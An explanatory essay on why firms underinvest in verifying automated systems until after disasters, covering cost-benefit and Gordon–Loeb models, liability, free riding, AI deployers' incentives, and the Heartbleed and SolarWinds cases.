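# Why firms underinvest in verification of automated systems until after a disaster

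## What is verification, and how much of it is enough?

Verification is the testing, review, proof or monitoring a firm does to try to show that a system does what it should. Firms that build or run automated systems often seem to do less of it than the possible losses would justify, then spend heavily on it after a disaster. The usual explanations are economic. Part of the loss falls on people outside the firm, nobody sees the disasters that verification prevents, insurers do little to reward care, and rules tend to follow disasters. Judging these explanations requires some idea of how much verification would be enough.

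An automated system is one that acts without a person approving each step. Examples are a program that sends orders to a stock exchange, the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, an update that installs itself on millions of computers, and an AI model that writes and runs code. Such systems can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

### Forms of checking

In a review, a second engineer reads the code or the design and looks for mistakes. In testing, the firm runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. This gives no direct information about inputs that nobody tried. In a staged release, the firm gives a new version to a small share of users or machines and widens the release only if no problems appear. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and a computer can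 usually check the proof. In monitoring, people or other programs watch the system after release and stop it when it goes wrong. Monitoring often does more to limit a failure than to prevent it.

Verification takes the specification as given. Checking whether the specification itself is right is a separate job, called validation. For example, a hospital pump's specification might require it to deliver whatever dose the nurse types in. Tests may show that it does so perfectly, but someone validating the pump would ask whether it should accept 50 from a nurse who meant to type 5.

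Assurance is evidence about a system's safety or reliability that people outside the development team can rely on. A firm that verifies a great deal but publishes none of the results gives its customers no assurance.

Software firms already spend heavily on checking. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that debugging, testing and verification can easily take 50 to 75% of the cost of developing a commercial program. So underinvestment cannot simply mean a small budget. The study describes deciding when to stop testing as the major problem for the industry, and lists developers' rules of thumb. Some released a product when a "sufficient" percentage of test cases ran successfully, or after measuring how much of the code the tests had exercised. Others watched the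 trend in serious defects, or waited until trial users' reports of problems levelled off. None of these rules involves comparing the cost of another month of testing with the loss it would prevent.

### The basic model

Economists would start from that comparison. Suppose a firm chooses a level of checking effort, v. The effort costs c(v), which rises with v. The chance that the system fails is p(v), which falls as v rises, usually by less and less. A failure causes a total loss of L, counting the harm to everyone, and the firm itself bears a share ϑ (theta) of that loss, the internalised share. A firm that cares only about its own money, and that treats a 2% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $2, will choose v to minimise

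c(v) + ϑ·p(v)·L

A firm keeps adding verification effort until one more dollar of checking reduces its own expected loss by only a dollar. This happens when c′(v) = −ϑ·p′(v)·L, where c(v) is the cost of effort v, p(v) is the probability of a failure, L is the total loss a failure causes, and ϑ is the share of that loss the firm bears. The social optimum sets ϑ = 1, because it counts every dollar of loss, whoever suffers it. When ϑ is smaller, each unit of checking saves the firm less, so the firm stops sooner. A firm underinvests when it spends less on verification than would minimise the sum of checking costs and everyone's expected losses.

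The NIST study describes the same gap in terms of software quality. A developer that can leave its customers with part of the cost of dealing with bugs after a sale picks a lower level of quality than the socially best one, which it would pick if it paid the whole cost itself. The study calls the difference a "quality gap".

Contracts, limits on liability and harm to strangers can all reduce ϑ below 1. Even when ϑ equals 1, a firm can verify too little if it misjudges p or L, or if the managers who set the budget have interests of their own.

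Suppose the failure of a system would cost $400 million in all. Without a certain check, the chance of failure is 2% a year. The check costs $3 million a year and lowers that chance to 1%.

| | Cost of checking | Expected loss to everyone | Total for everyone | Total for a firm that bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $0 | $8 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| With the check | $3 million | $4 million | $7 million | $5 million |

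The check costs $3 million and reduces expected losses by $4 million, so it is profitable if the firm bears the whole loss. If the firm bears half, the check saves it only $2 million, and skipping the check is more profitable. The firm profits from the check only if it bears more than three-quarters of the loss. When the firm skips the check, society loses an average of $1 million a year, even if everyone at the firm is careful and calculates correctly.

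### The Gordon–Loeb model

A well-known model of this kind, from computer security, is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). It models a firm deciding how much extra to spend on protecting a set of data. An attack occurs with some probability, succeeds with another (the data's "vulnerability"), and, if it succeeds, costs the firm a fixed sum. Multiplying the three gives E, the expected loss before any extra spending. The firm maximises the net benefit of its spending. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) states the same problem as minimising spending plus the remaining expected loss, which is the form above with only the firm's own loss counted.

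Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending always lowers the chance of a breach, at a diminishing rate, and never quite to zero. To get numbers they also needed a formula for how fast the chance falls, and they tried two families of formulas. In the simplest member of one family, spending z leaves an expected loss of E/(1 + az), where a measures how productive the money is. The firm then minimises

z + E/(1 + az)

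The next dollar stops paying for itself when aE/(1 + az)² = 1, so the best amount to spend is (√(aE) − 1)/a, or nothing if that is negative. As a share of E, this peaks at a quarter, when aE = 4. For instance, if the expected loss is $400,000 and a = 0.00001, the firm should spend $100,000. That halves the expected loss to $200,000, and reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

Other members of the family raise (1 + az) to a power β. The highest possible share is then (β/(β + 1)) to the power β + 1, which rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. The second family has a quite different formula but the same ceiling, so in both families a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection, and it should usually spend much less.

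In the second family, very vulnerable data can be so expensive to protect that the best extra spending is zero. With the same value of a and a potential loss of $400,000, this happens once the vulnerability passes about 70%. A firm that spends little on a very vulnerable system may have calculated correctly, though it might do better not to run the system.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the 37% ceiling to a large array of formulas. The ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar cuts the remaining chance of failure by a proportion that does not grow. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives formulas that meet all the original assumptions but still call for spending close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed,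 the figure comes arbitrarily close to 100%. In these examples, a large enough budget almost eliminates the threat, so the later dollars are worth a lot. The same may be true of formal proof, because a half-finished proof guarantees very little.

Spending above the ceiling can also be worthwhile when protection can't be bought in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb assumed that it can, with no fixed cost, and noted that a fixed cost raises the best share of the expected loss to spend. The check in the example above can only be bought whole. It costs 37.5% of the $8 million expected loss, slightly above the ceiling, and is still worth buying.

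The 2002 model leaves out harm to outsiders. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version by Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues that includes it. The ceiling on socially worthwhile spending is then 37% of the total expected loss, which combines the firm's loss with the harm to outsiders. If the outside harm is more than about 1.72 times the firm's own loss, the total is more than 2.72 times the firm's loss, and the ceiling exceeds everything the firm itself expects to lose. This happens when ϑ is below about 0.37.

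The 2002 model has a single period, as though tools and training wore out completely within it. When Krutilla and colleagues let these assets last for years, protection became cheaper on balance, and the efficient amount of it went up.

Attackers who adapt to the defences make a larger difference. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the defender's optimal spending can be as high as the whole potential loss. This matters only for systems that somebody wants to break, because accidental bugs do not adapt. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes from their model because a decision-maker facing an immense loss would not treat a gamble as equal to its average outcome.

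Theorists are still extending the model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, adapts it to attacks that come in clusters. But Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of the original families of curves describes any real system, and without a measured curve, the 37% figure can't be used to determine whether a particular firm has checked enough.

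### A national estimate from 2002

In the NIST study, the research institute RTI tried to estimate how much poor software testing costs the US economy. It surveyed 10 developers and 179 users of design software in the car and aerospace industries, and 4 developers and 98 users of software in financial services. It then compared their costs with what they would be in two hypothetical cases. In the perfect case, developers find every bug at the stage of development in which it arose. In the "feasible" case, developers have better testing tools and users meet half as many bugs.

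Poor testing cost the car and aerospace group $1.8 billion a year and the financial group $3.3 billion, compared with the perfect world. RTI converted such results into costs of about $70,000 per software tester, $459 per manufacturing worker and $362 per service worker, then scaled these up to the whole country. The national totals were $59.5 billion a year compared with the perfect world and $22.2 billion compared with the feasible one, or about 0.6% and 0.2% of national output at the time. Software users, rather than developers, bore more than half of each total.

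The study describes its $59.5 billion national figure as an approximation, and the two sectors it surveyed made up only 5% of the economy. The figure leaves out households, government, and software whose failure can kill, where the largest losses might lie. It also doesn't measure underinvestment. A NIST summary (2021) defines inadequate testing as "failure to identify and remove software bugs in real time", a standard that no firm could have met with the tools of 2002. RTI estimated the cost of the shortcomings in those tools and methods, so a firm could have invested the right amount in using them and still have added to the total.

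### Why a disaster alone proves little

Even an enormous loss does not by itself show that the firm should have checked more. In the model, the best level of checking still leaves some chance of failure, so some firms that check as much as they should will have disasters. A firm that buys the $3 million check above still runs a 1% chance each year of a $400 million failure, which is an expected loss of $4 million a year. If removing that risk would cost another $5 million a year, the risk is worth taking.

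Gordon and Loeb's paper opens with a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a security breach within a year, with losses averaging over $2 million among those who gave figures. From this they concluded that many firms appeared to invest too little. That may be true, but breaches would also be frequent and costly if every firm had followed the paper's advice.

Case studies also have a selection problem, because people choose the cases after a failure. The cases of Knight Capital, the Boeing 737 MAX and widely shared software are all famous because the systems failed. Investigators rarely examine firms that skipped similar checks but had no failure.

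An experiment on negligence law found that knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgment of the odds. American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a party may be liable for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the injury times its size. For a precaution that would remove the whole risk, this is the social comparison above. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply the formula fairly after an accident. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour tape, with slides, about a city that could pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. Some heard the story as a planning hearing before any flood, and others as a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery. Every group had to use a critical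 probability that the experimenters had calculated from Hand's formula.

According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of those who knew about the flood thought the city should have. In some trial versions, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways things could have turned out, but this made no significant difference. The sample was small, and the groups differed in setting as well as knowledge. A courtroom may prompt blame in a way that a planning committee does not. Still, the result fits a very large literature on hindsight bias.

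The outcome still deserves some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that bad decisions produce bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. In the running example, suppose that 100 firms run the system and half of them buy the check. In an average year, the 50 that skip it have one failure between them, and the 50 that buy it have half a failure. Someone who hears only that a firm has failed should therefore raise the probability that it skipped the check from one in two to two in three. The remaining third of failures happen at firms that bought the check.

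### What would count as evidence

More convincing evidence dates from before the failure. One kind is a cheap check that the firm knew about and skipped. The lower the price, the harder it is to excuse skipping the check with an argument about the odds. With $400 million at stake, a $3 million check has to cut the yearly chance of failure by 0.75 percentage points to be worth buying, and honest people could disagree about whether it would. A $30,000 check has to cut it by only 0.0075 percentage points. If the firm had the cheap check on a list, or competitors used it routinely, the case against the firm depends little on hindsight. It is still unclear whether the cause was a low ϑ or a plain mistake.

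An ignored warning is similar evidence, provided somebody wrote it down at the time. It counts for less if the firm was receiving many other warnings. An engineer's memo that names the fault and its likely consequence is much stronger evidence than one entry in a list of a thousand possible problems, most of which never occurred.

The last kind is a jump in spending after a disaster even though the risk has not changed. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) examined four companies that had suffered major security breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. It found that firms increase their security spending immediately and significantly after such a breach, and linked this to a "wait-and-see" approach to investment. Because the four firms were chosen for their breaches, the study cannot show how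 common this is. A jump also doesn't prove an earlier mistake, because a failure gives a firm new information about the risk. A US federal rule of evidence likewise limits this inference by generally barring plaintiffs from using later fixes to prove negligence.

The size of the jump can help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the firm in the example had thought its yearly chance of failure equally likely to be 1% or 3%, for an average of 2%. After one failure, the higher figure is three times as likely as the lower, and the average rises to 2.5%. If the check still halves the risk, it now saves $5 million a year in total, but only $2.5 million for a firm that bears half the loss, so the $3 million check still costs that firm more than it saves. If the firm buys the check anyway, the rise from 2% to 2.5% does not fully explain the purchase. The firm may have badly misjudged the odds before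 the failure, or it may expect customers, courts and regulators to make it bear a larger share of the next loss.

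## Why does the firm not bear the full cost of its system's failure?

In the running example, a firm that bears half of a $400 million loss skips a check that is worth its cost to society as a whole. Several factors can lead a firm to skip such a check. Some lower ϑ, the share of the loss that the firm bears. Others don't change ϑ but make each dollar of checking less effective or make checking more expensive for the firm.

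### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and is not included in the price. If a faulty update stops a hospital's computers, the patients whose operations are cancelled that day have no contract with the software firm. Unless the law makes the firm compensate them, it does not bear their losses. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concludes that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity, and calls this underinvestment rational.

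The version of the Gordon–Loeb model that counts such harm is by Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou and dates from 2015. The simplest formula from the original model gives an idea of how much difference outside harm makes to a firm's spending. A firm that bears a share ϑ of the total expected loss E will spend (√(aϑE) − 1)/a, or nothing if that is negative, where a is again the productivity of the money. With a total expected loss of $400,000 and a = 0.00001, as before, the results are:

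| Share of the loss the firm bears (ϑ) | Firm's spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 1/2 | $41,000 | $283,000 | $324,000 |
| 1/4 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Spending on protection falls faster than the firm's share of the loss does. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss spends nothing, because even the first dollar of protection would save it only a dollar.

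### Limited assets

Courts can make a firm pay for harm to strangers, but only up to the value of its assets. A party that cannot pay the full damages it causes is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs x. An accident happens with probability p(x) and causes a loss ℓ, which is more than the injurer's assets, y. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ, but a risk-neutral injurer who is liable for every accident minimises x + p(x)y. So ϑ, the share of the loss that the firm bears, can't be higher than y/ℓ, however well the courts work.

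A firm worth $100 million therefore bears at most a quarter of the $400 million loss in the running example. The $3 million check saves this firm only $1 million a year, and would pay for itself only if the firm were worth more than $300 million. But the same firm would bear all of a $50 million loss, so limited assets most weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever its system causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. If courts treat buying the check as due care, a firm that buys it owes nothing, while a firm that skips it has a 2% chance of losing everything. Buying the check is then the better choice for any firm worth more than $150 million. A firm worth $200 million would therefore buy it under negligence, but skip it under strict liability. Shavell proves the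 general version of this result. The result depends on courts recognising due care, which hindsight makes harder. If juries hold firms liable even when they bought the check, the negligence rule loses its advantage.

Limited assets also affect the decision to run the system at all. Even with the check, the system in the example costs society $7 million a year in checking and expected losses, so it should run only if it is worth more than $7 million a year. Under strict liability, a firm worth $100 million can run it unchecked and expect to pay $2 million a year, so the firm profits if the system earns more than that. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

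Small firms are the obvious examples of firms that may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause, but Shavell notes that a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets. A large company can also limit its exposure by putting a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets. The obvious remedies are to require firms to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both can shut out some firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

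### Dependence on other firms' care

When several firms depend on the same system, its reliability is a public good, because they all benefit from it no matter who did the work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. In the total effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when several firms look for bugs in code they all use. Each firm's checking makes the others' less necessary. In the weakest link case, reliability depends on the least careful firm, so no firm gains by being more careful than that one. In the best shot case, only the greatest effort counts. If one firm's discovery of a bug lets everyone fix it, the others can wait for that firm to find it.

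Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Suppose a review always finds the fault and costs the reviewer a tenth of what they would lose if the fault got through. A lone reviewer always does the review. Two reviewers who can't see whether the other has done it may each skip it 10% of the time, since at that rate checking and skipping cost each of them the same on average. Both then skip it 1% of the time. By the same reasoning, three reviewers would all skip it about 3% of the time.

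Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask in *Interdependent Security* whether a firm has enough reason to protect itself when its risk also depends on what others do. In their first example, an airline that screens its own bags carefully may still receive a dangerous one from another airline.

This two-firm version for software uses much higher risks than the running example so that the effect is easy to see. Each firm has a system worth $100 million, which it can lose only once. A firm that doesn't check its system has a 40% chance of losing it to its own faults, and a separate 25% chance of passing on a fault that destroys the other firm's system. A check costs $35 million and removes the danger from a firm's own faults, but doesn't protect it against the other firm's. The table gives each firm's expected total cost.

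| | Firm B checks | Firm B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A checks** | A: $35 million; B: $35 million | A: $60 million; B: $40 million |
| **Firm A does not check** | A: $40 million; B: $60 million | A: $55 million; B: $55 million |

If B checks, A's total cost is $35 million if it also checks and $40 million if it doesn't. If B doesn't check, A's total cost is $60 million if it checks and $55 million if it doesn't. A therefore does better by doing whatever B does, so the two stable outcomes are that both firms check or neither does. Kunreuther and Heal find the same pair of outcomes for a wide range of costs and risks when the firms are identical. In this example, each firm would be $20 million better off if both checked than if neither did, but a firm that checks alone is worse off.

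A's check is worth less to A when B is careless, because a fault from B may destroy A's system anyway. The check lowers A's expected loss by $40 million if B also checks, but by only $30 million if B doesn't. With ten careless neighbours, each with its own 25% chance of passing on a fault, the reduction would be about $2 million. If neither firm has checked, A's check would also save B $15 million. It is therefore worth $45 million to the two firms together, but A counts only its own $30 million.

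The same arithmetic can also give firms a reason to check. Suppose there are three such firms and the check costs $25 million. If the other two don't check, checking saves a firm only $22.5 million, so none of them does it. If one firm can be persuaded to check, the savings for each of the others rise to at least $30 million, so they check too. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* calls this "tipping behavior" and suggests that governments may do best to focus on persuading a few key firms.

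### A model of many AI deployers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the free-riding argument to firms that deploy AI agents. A firm that invests in verification pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, because the precedents, tools and safety knowledge it produces make verification easier for everyone.

The model has a continuum of deployers, meaning infinitely many firms that are each too small to affect the total. Each firm chooses an amount of verification effort v at a cost of κ(v), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. 𝒱 is the effort of all the firms added together. The paper's first-order condition, which is supposed to describe the point at which firms stop adding effort, is

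κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L_a · ∂s_v/∂𝒱

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ′(v) | What one more unit of effort costs a firm |
| ϑ | The fraction of the social loss that each firm bears |
| τ | Alignment: how closely the agents do what people intend, from 0 to 1 |
| L_a | The amount of work that firms have AI agents do |
| s_v | The share of that work that people can afford to verify |
| ∂s_v/∂𝒱 | How much this share rises with one more unit of total effort |

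The verifiable share also depends on B, the most a firm will pay to verify a task, which is held fixed here. The social loss is (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a, the amount of unverified work multiplied by how far the agents depart from what people want. So the right-hand side of the condition is ϑ times the loss that one more unit of total effort prevents. Catalini and colleagues conclude that, as in the basic model, firms verify too little whenever ϑ is below 1. As ϑ approaches zero, firms stop verifying altogether.

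However, the condition doesn't follow from the assumptions. In a continuum of firms, a firm that doubles its effort leaves the total unchanged, so it pays for the extra effort and prevents none of the loss. Its best choice is therefore no effort, even when ϑ equals 1.

One way to repair the argument is to assume a limited number of firms. With ten firms of equal size, the condition holds for each firm, provided that costs and effort are scaled to the firm's size and ϑ means its share of the whole industry's loss. But the ten shares add up to at most 1 unless the firms pay more than the total harm, so each firm's ϑ is at most 0.1, even under a perfect liability law. With a thousand firms, it is at most 0.001.

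Another repair is to assume that a firm's checking reduces the harm from its own agents. Catalini and colleagues do this later in the paper, where each firm pays a price, also written ℓ, for its own unverified and misaligned work. A firm then spends more on verification if the price is higher, it uses more agents, or its agents are less well aligned. It underinvests if the price is lower than the harm to society. This version doesn't require one firm's choices to change the total.

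Checking probably reduces harm from both the firm's own system and other firms' systems. Suppose a check costs $3 million a year and prevents $2 million a year of expected harm from the firm's own system. By spreading tools and lessons, it also prevents $2 million a year of expected harm from other firms' systems. The check is worth its cost to society, but a firm that pays for all the harm its own system causes will still skip it. So the paper's conclusion that firms verify too little still holds, but making each firm fully liable for its own failures would not be enough to fix the problem.

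### Buyers who cannot see the checking

When a failure harms only the customer, price gives the firm a reason to check its systems only if customers can tell which ones it has checked. Customers would then pay more for those systems because they are less likely to fail.

In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose buyers would pay $10 million for a checked system and $6 million for an unchecked one. A system costs $5 million to build and another $3 million to check. If buyers can see the difference, a seller makes $2 million on a checked system and only $1 million on an unchecked one. If they can't, and they think half the systems on the market are checked, they will offer about $8 million for any system. A seller then makes nothing on a checked system and $3 million on an unchecked one. As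 sellers stop checking, buyers lower their offers to $6 million, and anyone who still sells a checked system loses $2 million on it.

Akerlof's sellers could not change the quality of their used cars, but a software firm chooses whether to verify its system, so good products may never be made. Catalini and colleagues expect this in the market for AI agents' work, with cheap, unaudited agents driving out carefully verified ones. Assurance that buyers trust would prevent this if it cost less than the premium they would pay for it.

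### Developer or operator?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, show how hidden quality interacts with liability. In the model, an expert such as a doctor, called the operator, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a client. The operator can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is correct unless it is a hallucination, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the operator can't see how much it spends. The operator can pay to check the advice, which gives some chance of catching a hallucination.

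In De Chiara and colleagues' model, an operator who is liable for harm to the client makes the right decisions about when to check and when to take the risk. But the developer invests nothing in reliability beyond what the existing technology provides, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If buyers can observe the system's reliability, the developer invests the right amount, even though the operator still pays for accidents.

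If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, but the operator may become careless. In the paper's numerical example, a liable operator ignores the AI if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, the operator checks any advice to take the risky option, and above 89% it follows that advice without checking. If the developer is liable, the same operator never checks, however unreliable the system is. An operator with more of a reputation to lose would behave differently, and might even check too much.

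The developer's care and the operator's care also substitute for each other. In the same illustration, the operator catches 80% of hallucinations, so a liable developer gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in reliability as it would if the operator never checked. Better human checking can therefore lead the developer to choose an inefficiently unreliable system.

De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the operator liable can be better than holding the developer liable only when it leads the operator to do checking that is worth its cost. Once the basic technology is reliable enough, developer liability is always better, because nobody needs to check and only the developer can still make improvements. If the two share liability, a larger share for the operator improves the operator's checking but weakens the developer's reason to invest, so no split gives both the full incentive.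 The main model assumes one developer and a liable party that can always pay in full, and the results would change if that party's assets were limited.

### Races to market

Checking takes time, and a rival may use that time to win customers. Suppose the firm in the running example bears the whole $400 million loss, so that the $3 million check saves it $4 million a year. Suppose also that the check delays a release, and customers worth $2 million a year in profit go to a competitor that didn't wait. The check now costs the firm $5 million, so the firm skips it. Most of the extra $2 million isn't a cost to society, because the competitor gains what the firm loses. Competition can therefore prevent a worthwhile check even when ϑ equals 1.

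If both firms checked, neither would lose customers and each would be $1 million better off than if neither did. But a firm that skipped the check while its rival did it would be $2 million better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by skipping the check whatever the other does. In the earlier example of interdependent security, a firm that trusted its neighbour to check would want to check too. Here it would still want to skip, so the firms would need a rule or an enforceable agreement.

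Timing makes the problem worse, because the firm loses the customers now, while the failure may come years later or never. A firm that wants a 15% annual return counts a $4 million loss five years away as about $2 million today. A start-up that will go bankrupt if it comes second may not count the loss at all.

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports the view of Catalini and colleagues that competitive pressure gives some companies a reason to deploy AI before people have fully checked it. Their formal model of a race concerns countries. Each country wants its own AI capability to be high and its rival's to be low, and alignment work slows capability down, so in equilibrium both do the minimum of alignment work. But the formula for a country's security doesn't include harm from its own AI, so a country with no rival would make the same choice. The pressure to race is plausible, but this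 model doesn't show that rivalry causes the neglect.

### Reputation, contracts and share prices

One objection is that firms already bear much more of the loss than the theory assumes. *Is There a Market Failure In Cybersecurity?* argues that an externality doesn't necessarily mean a market failure, because private parties often find ways to account for the cost without government intervention.

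Contracts can make a firm bear more of the cost of failure, through a warranty that the customer demands or the seller offers. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material that its AI software generates. They suggest that such a promise can attract users and also commit the company to invest in avoiding infringement, since it will pay for its own mistakes. Warranties could work for other failures too, but they don't protect victims who are neither customers nor able to claim compensation from one.

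Concern for its reputation can also give a firm a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, because its customers may leave if it hurts someone else. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, an operator who fears for their reputation may check the AI's advice even when the developer would pay all the damages. Reputation can even raise ϑ above 1. If a bug does $1 million of harm and drives away customers worth $10 million in profit, the firm loses far more than society does, because its competitors gain most of those customers. A firm in that position might check too much. But reputation has these effects only if customers find out about the failure, trace it to the right firm and can switch to another.

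Share prices reflect all of these losses, including the future profits that investors no longer expect, but they can't fall below zero. If a firm is worth $100 million in total, including its reputation and expected earnings, then damages, lost customers and angry investors together can't cost its owners more than $100 million. The firm's share of the cost of a $400 million disaster, ϑ, is still at most a quarter.

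The reply is therefore most convincing for moderate losses at large, well-known firms whose customers can see what went wrong and switch to a competitor. It is also convincing when a system mainly puts the firm's own money at risk, as an automated trading program does, because the firm then bears most of the loss even if nobody sues and no customers leave.

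## Who pays to check software that everyone shares?

Customers and courts can put little pressure on the developers of open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, copy and use without paying. Almost every commercial program contains some. If the code fails, its developers have no sales to lose and usually no money to pay damages.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that sets up encrypted connections between web browsers and servers. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a bug in it, called Heartbleed, that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Major organisations worldwide used OpenSSL, yet the bug had gone unnoticed for two years, according to OpenForum Europe, a think tank.

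Eleven developers, most of them volunteers, maintained the code. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) reports that the foundation handling the project's contracts employed one full-time developer and had received $2,000 in donations the year before. Kamp, in *Quality Software Costs Money*, estimates that $2,000 buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, and the project had more than half a million lines of code. The foundation also earned money from consulting, never more than $1 million, but that money paid for work its clients ordered. Its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, wanted at least six full-time developers who wouldn't have to look for commercial work.

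Six developers would have cost only about $650,000 a year, based on ZDNet's *Core Infrastructure Initiative just first step in open source funding*, which treats $325,000 as roughly three years' wages for a mid-level developer. If a bug like Heartbleed would cost one large company $10 million, paying for all six is worthwhile for that company only if they lower the yearly chance of such a bug by at least 6.5 percentage points. If a dozen such companies split the bill, each pays about $54,000 and a reduction of 0.54 points is enough, but each would rather the other eleven paid.

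Free riding may not be the whole explanation. Users of Varnish, an open-source program that speeds up websites, paid Kamp to maintain it. Smaller firms kept the project going, and only one of the big companies that relied on it contributed. If free riding were the only problem, one would expect the large users to pay and the small ones to free ride, because large users have the most to lose. Kamp thinks the head of a small company is likely to know which open-source programs it uses, while in a large company a request for money gets lost before it reaches anyone who can approve it. Few people had heard of OpenSSL before 2014, so many of its users probably never decided against paying for it.

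After Heartbleed, small donors gave OpenSSL about $9,000. Within weeks of the bug's disclosure, the Linux Foundation launched a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, pledged it $3.9 million over three years. All critical open-source projects would have to share that $1.3 million a year, and Marquess's six developers alone would have used up half of it. Sixteen months after Heartbleed, OpenForum Europe found that 19 companies had joined and that the fund was paying for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The fund had also just started a badge scheme in which projects assess their own security practices.

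In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the fund into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation, whose Alpha-Omega project pays for security work on widely used open-source software.

The pledges are fairly good evidence that the companies had been spending too little. Heartbleed gave them new information about the risk of bugs, but they could have learned at any time, by asking, that only one employee worked on the code full time. It's less certain that six developers would have found the Heartbleed bug.

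### SolarWinds

Paying customers don't guarantee enough checking either. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service used Orion to get into the networks of several US federal agencies, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO.

The attackers got into the system that turns SolarWinds' source code into the finished program and added hidden code to Orion updates released between March and June 2020. The source code stayed clean, according to company filings reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), so even a line-by-line review of it would have missed the hidden code. Customers installed the updates because they came from SolarWinds, and keeping software up to date is normally good security practice.

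SolarWinds first said that up to 18,000 of Orion's roughly 33,000 customers might have installed an affected version (Krebs on Security, 2020). Five months later, the company estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100. Some customers had never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet access. The attackers ignored most of the rest. The warning came from a customer, the security company FireEye, which had just suffered an intrusion.

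SolarWinds could have caught the tampering by building the program separately in several places and comparing the results. After the breach it began doing this in three environments, each with its own login details. It also said that its old build process was common throughout the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's true, SolarWinds was no more careless on this point than its competitors, and the missing check suggests that the whole industry had overlooked a risk.

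The direct costs to SolarWinds were modest. MSSP Alert's *SolarWinds Revenue, Earnings After Security Breach* reports $3.5 million in one-time expenses in the last weeks of 2020. CRN's *SolarWinds To Spend Up To $25M On Security Following Attack* reports that the company planned to spend another $20 million to $25 million in 2021 on security, higher insurance costs and professional fees. That is about 3% of a year's revenue, and insurers covered part of the cost of the incident.

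SolarWinds mostly kept its customers. It reported revenue of $716.8 million in 2020 and $718.6 million in 2021. Sales of new licences fell by a fifth, but recurring revenue from existing customers rose by 5%. The company went from an operating profit of $52 million to an operating loss of $33 million, though rising sales and research costs account for much of the change. Its chief executive told Fortune (2021) that renewals were almost back to their historical levels within a year. By 2024, its revenue had reached $797 million.

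The customers' losses are hard to total because they include whatever the stolen information was worth to Russian intelligence. In June 2021, six months after the discovery, several agencies still hadn't finished responding to the breach. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quote GAO's finding that six agencies lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks.

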